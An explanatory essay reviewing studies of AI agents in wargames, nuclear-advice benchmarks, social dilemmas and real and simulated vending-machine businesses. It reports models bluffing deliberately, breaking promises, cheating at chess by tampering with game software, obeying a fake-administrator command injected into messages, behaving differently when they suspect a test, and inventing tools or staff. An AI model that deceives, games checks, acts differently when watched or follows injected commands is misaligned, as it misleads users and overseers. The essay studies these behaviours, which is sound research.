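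The numbers are small, and if the type of game made no difference, a swing as large as Claude's or GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about six times in a hundred. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so games with a deadline had different stakes from the others. In two of the four deadline scenarios the player faces destruction, and the briefing for one of them includes the words "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to that rather than to the deadline.

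But nobody's survival was at stake in the contest over mining rights, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games, so I expect the deadline explains much of the change. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether it does. Either way, a tester who had used only the open-ended scenarios would have described GPT-5.2 as passive.

### Signals that did not match actions

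For actions below 200 on the ladder, where little was at stake, Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, Claude did something more severe than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases, and above 500 in 60 per cent. Its opponents could see its last five signals and actions but still failed to adjust. When GPT-5.2's actions didn't match its signals, it more often did less than it had announced. Gemini's mismatches went in both directions about equally.

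A model chooses its signal and its action on the same turn, so a change of circumstances cannot explain the difference between them. Claude's written reasoning also suggests that the mismatch was deliberate. Before one nuclear attack, it wrote that the rival probably expected more restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation" (quoted in Payne). However, the design encourages bluffing because the model has to give its public statement and its private choice separately.

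The board game *Diplomacy* centers on promises between players. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate, often in private, and then submit their orders at the same time, so players are free to break their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets language models play the full game without special training.

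To measure how reliable the models were, they followed four of them through eight games each, always playing France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and a second checked them against France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises, the lowest rate, and Kimi K2 broke 51.2 per cent, the highest. The kind of promise mattered more than the model:

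| Promise | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 29.9% (Kimi K2) |
| Not to attack, or to help defend | 18.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 49.3% (Kimi K2) |
| To join an attack | 59.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 78.1% (Mistral Small) |
| To support another player's unit | 65.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 76.0% (Mistral Small) |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that limited their freedom. But the difficulty of writing orders could also explain at least some of the figures. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, while supporting another player's unit requires a correctly written order of a kind that the models rarely used and often got wrong. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so their count could include models that tried to help but got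 the order wrong. Their automated judges also agreed only moderately well when the team tested them on 50 messages.

The wording of the instructions affected how the models played. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand aggressive play, the share of Mistral Small's orders that kept a unit in place fell from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent. Another small model, Devstral Small, went from winning three games in ten to winning nine.

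In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, and lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time. A command from a fake administrator, inserted into a diplomatic message, succeeded 31 per cent of the time. The experiment tested only one target, a small model, so the rates may not apply to stronger models. But an agent that negotiates with other companies' agents may receive messages containing similar commands.

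Cheating is more serious than breaking a promise in *Diplomacy*, which the rules allow. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to beat a much stronger chess program. Some of the models sometimes cheated by interfering with the software that ran the game. A tester who looked only at the result would have recorded a win, which is a good reason to read the transcript as well.

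### Dilemmas with a single move

In GT-HarmBench, Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,535 single-choice scenarios, each with the structure of one of six classic games. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from suitable entries in a public catalogue of AI risks. The models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together in 39 per cent of cases.

The rate depended heavily on the game. The models cooperated 47 per cent of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They cooperated 57 per cent of the time in a Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too and a bad one otherwise. In Chicken, where the worst outcome is that neither side gives way, they made the better choice 77 per cent of the time. In the few scenarios without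 conflict, they almost always chose correctly, which suggests that they understood the format.

Differences between models were largest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 per cent of these scenarios, DeepSeek V3.2 in 8 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. Whether the low scores are failures depends on the agent's job, since textbook game theory recommends defecting when the game is played once, and a client might want an agent that does so. Low scores in the Stag Hunt, such as GPT-5.2's 31 per cent, are harder to defend, because a player there gains nothing by defecting against a partner who cooperates.

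A model's score in one game was also a poor predictor of its score in another. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas but 85 per cent of the Stag Hunts. It apparently defected when that offered an advantage, and otherwise relied on the other side to cooperate.

Cobben and colleagues then modified the games, for example by letting the players communicate or commit in advance. These changes improved the results by up to 31 per cent, and mediation helped most. An organisation that can't retrain a model may still be able to change the terms on which its agents deal with others.

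### Choosing targets in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models respect legal limits on the use of force. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose the actions in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions of the world.

All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also scored the models' choices by the civilian casualties they were expected to cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns, so a short test would have made the models look more careful than they were.

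These were public models with no military adaptation, and all three are now old. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how a system built for an army would behave. The nearly fourfold difference in civilian strikes between Llama and Gemini is still useful to a buyer because it shows that the choice of model can affect an armed force's legal risk.

### Advice on nuclear policy

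Governments are much more likely to ask a model for advice on nuclear weapons than to let it control them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues therefore tested what models recommend. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the AI company Scale AI, used a benchmark of 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, gave each version to eight models five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

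This test is multiple-choice, with no tools, no opponent and no second turn, so it measures models rather than complete agents. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options are to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in between 8 per cent of answers (ERNIE 4.5) and 23 per cent (GLM-4.7). Nearly all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up under 2 per cent of every model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation and also most likely to recommend nuclear use.

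Part of the gap between under 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent comes from how the results are counted. Payne's games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about a fifth of such games (1 − 0.98¹¹). The rest of the gap has to come from other differences between the tests, such as the presence of an opponent and a reward for escalating. GPT-5.2 took part in both tests, so the choice of models cannot be the whole explanation.

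The models often gave different answers when asked the same escalation question again. All five answers to a question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked the same question a minute apart could therefore get different advice on whether to threaten nuclear force. With DeepSeek V3.2, 78 per cent of the nuclear answers came from questions that it answered differently on other runs. But a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent.

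The nuclear share depended heavily on which country the models were advising. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ and Pakistan's threatens early use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike had less effect, raising the share by at most 8 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for three of the models.

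Restraint in a crisis did not always carry over to other questions. Nearly every answer advised states against building nuclear weapons, but GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements about 70 per cent of the time. The yes-or-no format probably inflated that rate. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

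Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) warns against using its results to rank models for nuclear work. That warning seems right, because the answers changed a lot between runs and topics.

### What recurs and what depends on the model

The most consistent result is that models make threats much more readily than they take the most extreme actions. At least one side made nuclear signals in every one of Payne's games, but only one player deliberately chose all-out war. In the nuclear benchmark, threats greatly outnumbered recommendations to use nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring, because threats in Payne's games usually failed to make the other side back down, and accidents turned two very severe actions into all-out war.

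Behaviour also depended at least as much on the situation as on the model. In the nuclear benchmark, changing the country moved the average nuclear share by 21 points, while the most and least escalatory models differed by 15 points. Deadlines, the type of promise and the payoff structure had similarly large effects elsewhere.

Models differed in how far they escalated and what prompted them to, and few behaved consistently across tests. DeepSeek V3.2 looks combative in the nuclear benchmark and the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet it made the better choice in 87 per cent of the Chicken scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the more restrained advisers in a crisis, but it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, made strategic nuclear threats in most of Payne's games.

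Newer versions are not reliably more cooperative. In GT-HarmBench, GPT-4o made the better choice in 76 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.1 in 64 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 63 per cent. All the models in these studies are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest performers in Epoch AI's board-game test. The earlier models' results are little help in predicting how those two would behave in a crisis.

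## Is the behaviour the model's own, or produced by the game?

A model that escalates because of how its developer trained it may do the same when a defence ministry uses it. The risk may be much lower if the model escalates because a game rewards severity. To find out which is the cause, researchers have to change one feature of the game at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

### What a game between models measures

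Some commentators took Payne's tournament as a preview of how a real nuclear crisis might go. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call this a category error, because a game without people produces data only about models. States have never fought a nuclear war against each other, so strategists study how officials and experts make judgements in invented ones. These players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk, and afterwards they explain why they ignored one report or trusted another.

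Whether Gemini backs down is weak evidence of whether a Russian president would, which is a good objection to using such games to forecast wars. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how strange people are.

But an official considering Gemini as an adviser wants to know about Gemini, and so needs data about models. Panda and Reddie accept that researchers can learn about what Payne calls machine psychology from the games. Matlin (2026) goes further, arguing in *Position* that the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test agents that influence decisions.

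### What the models have read

Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of their training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer works explain how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun or how to live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since a threat deters only if the other side believes it. Officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training text. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and did not test it.

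*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Nine models advised Alpha, a state with nuclear weapons, against Beta, which had none. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds and let the model choose only the last move, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). In one scenario Alpha was already certain to win, so a launch was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of its English runs, but in none of its Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of its runs in English and 13 per cent in Japanese.

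The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English, launches fell from 93 to 37 per cent of runs. One possible reason is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Japanese has a prefix for things irradiated by the bomb, used for survivors, pianos and streetcars. But nobody outside the companies that train the models can inspect the training text to check this. Five of the nine models also launched in most runs whatever the language.

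League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a more obvious case of a model repeating what it had read. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of the situation on the board. Even so, they doubt that training text explains nuclear escalation.

### The goal and the menu

League and Dawson's doubt comes from three games about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. In the first, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the researchers gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

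League and Dawson ran each game only a few times, so they treat the result as a hypothesis. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways: the players began without assigned goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. To find out which difference matters, they propose taking one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and running all four combinations:

- written moves, with goals the player sets;
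- written moves, with goals the game sets;
- moves from a menu, with goals the player sets;
- moves from a menu, with goals the game sets.

They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. They argue that if escalation depends on the structure of the game, the earlier studies measured the harness rather than the models.

Models given the same goal and the same options still behave very differently, so the game can't fully explain their behaviour. Touchent told all nine models that their leadership expected them to win. In the English runs of the scenario where Alpha was certain to win anyway, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Launching was the safest way to win under the rules, so GPT-5.2 was not playing badly, but the difference must come from the models. An assigned goal seems to bring out escalation in some models and not in others. Deployed agents nearly always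 work towards goals that someone else has set, so a buyer can't dismiss escalation just because a goal triggered it.

The evidence on menus is thinner. A menu is partly realistic, because planners do give leaders a short list of options, as Jensen and colleagues point out in defence of their multiple-choice test. How the harness presents a choice may matter as much as which options it includes. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), models drove tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the harness stopped the tractor and asked whether to drive over it with no penalty or swerve, usually losing two units of fuel. Separately, the model picked its next crop from a list that included a neighbour's corn.

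One version of the briefing told the models that they would be scored partly on their morality, without defining it. Without that line, all six reasoning models drove over at least 84 per cent of the animals they met, but with it, five of the six drove over fewer than 6 per cent. The line had no significant effect on how much corn they stole. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models applied the moral instruction only where the harness presented the choice directly. Killing a pig and taking corn differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't confirm this explanation.

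### A few words in the instructions

If a line in a briefing can have so large an effect, users may be able to prevent escalation by telling a model not to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a partial copy of the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. One small model, Mistral-7B, ran eight nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

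They tried two kinds of change. One lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The other added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
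| Ask the model to plan how to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. The conflict still grew over the 14 days, but by the last day the average score was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment is too narrow to support that. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so some of the restraint may have come from giving up on those aims. They regard Mistral-7B as a hard test because it had little safety training, and because the one model in the original study without training on human feedback had escalated most. But a model with weak tendencies may be easier to steer than one with strong tendencies. Several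 of Touchent's models launched almost every time, and changing the language hardly affected them.

Other text in a prompt can also weaken a helpful instruction. HarvestBench's briefing contained four bullet points on driving, left over from an earlier version of the game. They covered movement, fuel, harvesting and messages to the crew, and repeated that flattening things was free, but did not mention animals. With the bullets in place, Claude Sonnet 5 flattened 18 per cent of the animals it met and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39 per cent. Without them, the rates fell to about 3 and 4 per cent.

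A block of the same length about the weather and the radio had no such effect, so length was not the cause. The researchers could not trace the effect to a single bullet point, but they suspect that the section as a whole made the models reason like operators following a manual. A working agent's instructions are mostly material of this kind, so a sentence about restraint that works in a short test may have much less effect in a real harness.

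Seemingly neutral wording can matter just as much. In Touchent's test, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that, in a game about Greenland's sovereignty, framing the dispute in terms of law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

### More players and a known last round

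The structure of a game can make war more likely even when the wording barely changes. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents chose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Within a single round, the payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting.

Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. Some games had three players, some let players exchange public messages, and in others the players knew there would be exactly ten rounds. Every game stopped after ten rounds at most, so this last version changed only what the players knew. Each model played 20 games of each type against copies of itself, for 320 games in all.

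| Share of games ending in war | Basic game | Three players | Known last round | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Knowing which round was last had the largest effect, and game theory predicts it. In round ten, there are no later rounds in which to benefit from peace, so each player does better by attacking. Both players know this, so they have no reason to hold back in round nine either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Some agents wrote out this reasoning in full, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round. In Payne's tournament, the stakes changed along with the deadlines, but this result supports the idea that the deadlines themselves caused some of the escalation there.

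Adding a third player leads to war more often partly because one more player might attack. If each player had attacked independently and as often as in the two-player games, about 71 per cent of games would have ended in war. The actual figure was 81.3 per cent, so the models probably also became readier to strike first. Messages helped by letting players reassure each other. For example, one GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance.

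Sonnet's results show why it is hard to tell whether behaviour comes from the model or the game. It was the only model that never started a war in the basic game, but it became as warlike as the others when the game had a known last round.

### The referee

When players write their own moves, a referee has to decide what each move achieves. In the wargame that Elbaum and Panter adapted, a language model did this by writing a daily update on the state of the world, to which every nation then reacted. Matlin lists escalation through such rulings as one way these games can fail. Referees can't explain all the escalation, because fixed rules settled the moves in Payne's tournament. Those rules did, however, reward the more severe action.

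Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much a referee's rulings can vary. The test used 378 scripted actions from an exercise about the aftermath of a break-in by AI agents at the AI company Hugging Face. A die decided whether each action succeeded, and the referee set the roll needed. Epstein kept the rolls the same and changed only how the referee worked. Running an AI referee a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it could adjust the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number itself.

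A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight, so the totals concealed much of the difference. In a live crisis game, a reversed outcome on the second day could affect everything that follows. Epstein did not test this, because the players followed a script, and did not measure escalation either. But the result suggests that League and Dawson's experiment would have to use the same refereeing method for written and menu moves, even though written moves need a referee's judgement and menu moves can have fixed results.

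### How people play the same games

Escalation is weaker evidence against a model if people escalate in the same game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same crisis to 107 national security experts in 21 teams, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which each simulated whole teams. The teams advised the US president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon, then planned what to do after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

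Of the game's 21 actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. With only 21 human teams, the study could have missed moderate differences, so the true agreement may be lower.

The clearest differences were over the weapon. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically, while GPT-4 preferred to let it choose targets and leave the firing to a person. The models also reacted differently when the briefing included the president's priorities of protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the rules for holding fire, but no more likely to attack.

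Members of the simulated teams also made short statements and nearly always agreed, even when the researchers told them to debate. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did. As Panda and Reddie would expect, this is a strong reason not to use these models to stand in for particular people.

When the models chose actions without first simulating a discussion, they were less aggressive than the experts. Adding the discussion made them more aggressive and brought them closer to the experts' level. Both models are now very old, but a later comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), also found that both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first.

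People in wargames may themselves escalate more than real leaders do. League and Dawson write that games give players a strong bias towards action, and Panda and Reddie have the impression that wargames overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2024) points out that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane.

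The evidence for this gap is experts' judgements and historical examples, and nobody has measured it. If the gap exists, an agent that matches the experts in a game could still be more aggressive than a president would be in reality. But some of the agent's aggression might also come from treating the situation as a game, and would disappear if it believed the situation was real.

### When a model suspects a test

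A model's behaviour may therefore depend on whether it thinks the situation is real. Touchent found that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when the question was part of a board game. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether models can recognise tests, describes the risk that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, and the opposite risk that it may behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

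Brazilek and colleagues tested this by varying the briefing. In the standard version, they told the models to act as though the shift were real. In a second, they added that it was an evaluation and that someone was recording the models' actions. In a third, they said that the models' treatment of animals would count towards the score.

| Share of animals driven over | Standard briefing | Told it is an evaluation | Told that animals count |
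|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.4% |

Sonnet killed animals about half as often when it knew it was being evaluated. Haiku's rate also fell, but the drop could be due to chance. Both models nearly stopped killing animals once they knew what the score included, so knowing what a test measures seems to matter more than knowing that it is a test.

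The models' remarks about games poorly predicted their behaviour. DeepSeek V3.1 once reasoned that killing an animal was acceptable because it was only a game, yet it drove over 2.4 per cent of the animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about treating simulated livestock with respect but drove over 39 per cent.

Evidence from newer models is similarly mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots, including Claude Fable 5.2. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models expressed suspicion that they were being tested in 19 per cent of single-step episodes and 6 per cent of step-by-step episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the suspicious episodes, behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of its episodes with suspicion and 39 per cent of those without. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, because the most obvious hazards may be easier both to recognise as tests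 and to refuse. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the right answer to the test, but it poured because it decided that pouring was probably the expected response.

Fable's reasoning summaries contained no sign of suspicion, but summaries can leave things out. In *Trilemma* (2026), where agents represented different employees, 26 per cent treated the situation, the people or the data as invented. Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download, agents that suspected a test deceived others about as often as those that did not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

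Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open-weight models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, though not that the models act on it. Still, a tester can't conclude from a transcript without suspicion that the model thought the situation was real.

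*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines a measure of how much a model's behaviour differs between a task it recognises as a test and the same task in what looks like ordinary use. A buyer would want to know this difference, but one difficulty is that training can change both sides of the comparison. When OpenAI trained models not to scheme, the models took fewer covert actions but also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

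More realistic simulations may make it harder for models to tell that they are being tested, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used records of its own staff's coding sessions to check how realistic its tests are. But its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some tasks may reveal the test however realistic the simulation is, because people are unlikely to be using models for them yet. Commanding a nuclear-armed state is surely one of those tasks.

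## Does success or failure in simulation predict results in real work?

A simulation might predict results in real work poorly even if no model recognised it as a test. *Transfer* is the degree to which a result in a game predicts results in real work. It depends heavily on *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A driving theory exam is a valid test of whether someone knows the road signs, but a weak test of whether they can drive. Similarly, a business simulation may mostly measure whether an agent keeps accurate notes. Its scores would then transfer to jobs that depend on good notes and to few others.

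### What would prove transfer

The best proof would come from scoring the same agents twice, once in a simulation and once on the job. Each agent would have to keep its model and harness, because a change that helps one model can hurt another, as the Civilization V games showed. Researchers could then check whether the agents finished in the same order. One common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

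ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. ρ runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are the same. Suppose five agents run simulated shops and then real ones, where the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, which would be encouraging. With only three agents, even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in six.

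Researchers would also have to compare the kinds of error. An agent might lose $500 in a simulation because it forgot its orders, and $500 in a real shop because a customer tricked it. The scores would match, but fixing the agent's memory would not prevent the loss in the shop.

Trading could allow a cleaner comparison of simulation and real work than shopkeeping does. An agent could trade at live prices with pretend money in one account and real money in another, so the market would be the same for both. Any difference in results would then come from what pretend trading leaves out, such as orders that nobody fills or that move the price.

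### A vending machine in simulation and in an office

The closest existing pair of simulated and real tests comes from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent ran a simulated vending machine. It ordered stock by email and gave physical jobs, such as filling the machine, to a second agent.

In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived. It told the second agent to stock the missing goods, but the instruction failed. The model then searched for a support team that did not exist, sent emails about an imminent "critical business failure" and announced that it was closing the business. It objected to the fees that the simulation continued to charge.

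In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried something similar with real goods and customers. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The setup was still partly artificial, since Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without the agent knowing, played the wholesaler.

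The shop lost money. Claudius turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and a better harness. The agent, Claudius, could now always see what it had paid for each item, check prices with a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business grew to four machines in three cities, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

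Anthropic considers the required checks among the most useful changes. Adding a second agent as chief executive seems to have helped much less. The executive cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, so the two shared many blind spots.

The model and the harness changed together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. Still, the improvement shows that a poor result with one set of tools can be a bad predictor of how an agent will do with better ones. Anthropic's two accounts also give no simulation scores for the agents that ran the shop, so their rankings in simulation and in the shop can't be compared.

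Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers more shops, with seven machines, six models, over 500 customers and more than $14,000 in sales. No agent made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Agents in both reports traded as "Vendings and Stuff", so some of these machines were probably Anthropic's and the two reports are not fully independent.

### Errors in both settings, and errors that needed customers

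Several kinds of error appeared in both simulated and real businesses, although with different models:

| Error | In a simulation | In a real business |
|---|---|---|
| Treating an unfinished order as finished | Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock goods that had not arrived | Vendo, a purchasing agent, recorded items as bought when they were not |
| Turning a delay into an emergency | Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced the closure of its business | A Claude Sonnet 4 agent wrote of a "nuclear" payment crisis when staff were slow to handle refunds |
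| Repeating a corrected mistake | GLM-5.3-Flash asked for the same unavailable stock five days after finding out that it had run short | Claudius announced an end to discount codes and brought them back within days |

These matches suggest that a simulation can reveal weaknesses that also matter in real work. But they are selected incidents, and nobody has counted how often each error occurs in each setting. A list of matches also leaves out simulation errors that never appeared in a shop.

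The most expensive mistakes depended on customers who bargained, joked and lied. One agent in Andon Labs' report launched a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. A customer then talked it into selling $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent calculated that it owed goods costing about $493,000 against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. A simulation whose customers can only buy or not buy would never have produced this mistake.

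Other agents invented things to satisfy a customer. GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart and, when a staff member challenged it, described the tool's inputs in detail. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, made up a four-person pricing team and named each member, after noting in its reasoning that it should not invent real names.

In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius held a vote to name the chief executive agent. An employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. Claudius also offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions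 for January until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic suspects that much of this comes from training models to be helpful, which leads them to treat a customer as a friend.

These shops may have been harder to run than an ordinary one. Their customers worked at AI companies and tried to fool the agents, usually several times a day at every site. Andon Labs admits that this sacrifices some realism. In other ways the shops were easier to run, because staff stepped in when things went wrong and reviewed some of the agents' messages. For example, a human reviewer stopped an email in which one agent tried to license language algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a vending machine customer. Even a real-world trial can therefore be a poor test of how well an agent would run a normal shop.

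### Do the simulated rankings hold up with real money?

Andon Labs has since made its simulation more realistic. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in the bank at the end. According to Epoch AI's write-up, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version draws on lessons from real deployments and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. Some agreement between the simulation and the real shops is therefore expected, so it is weaker evidence that simulated results predict real ones than if the two were independent.

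Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances:

| Model | Balance at the end | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

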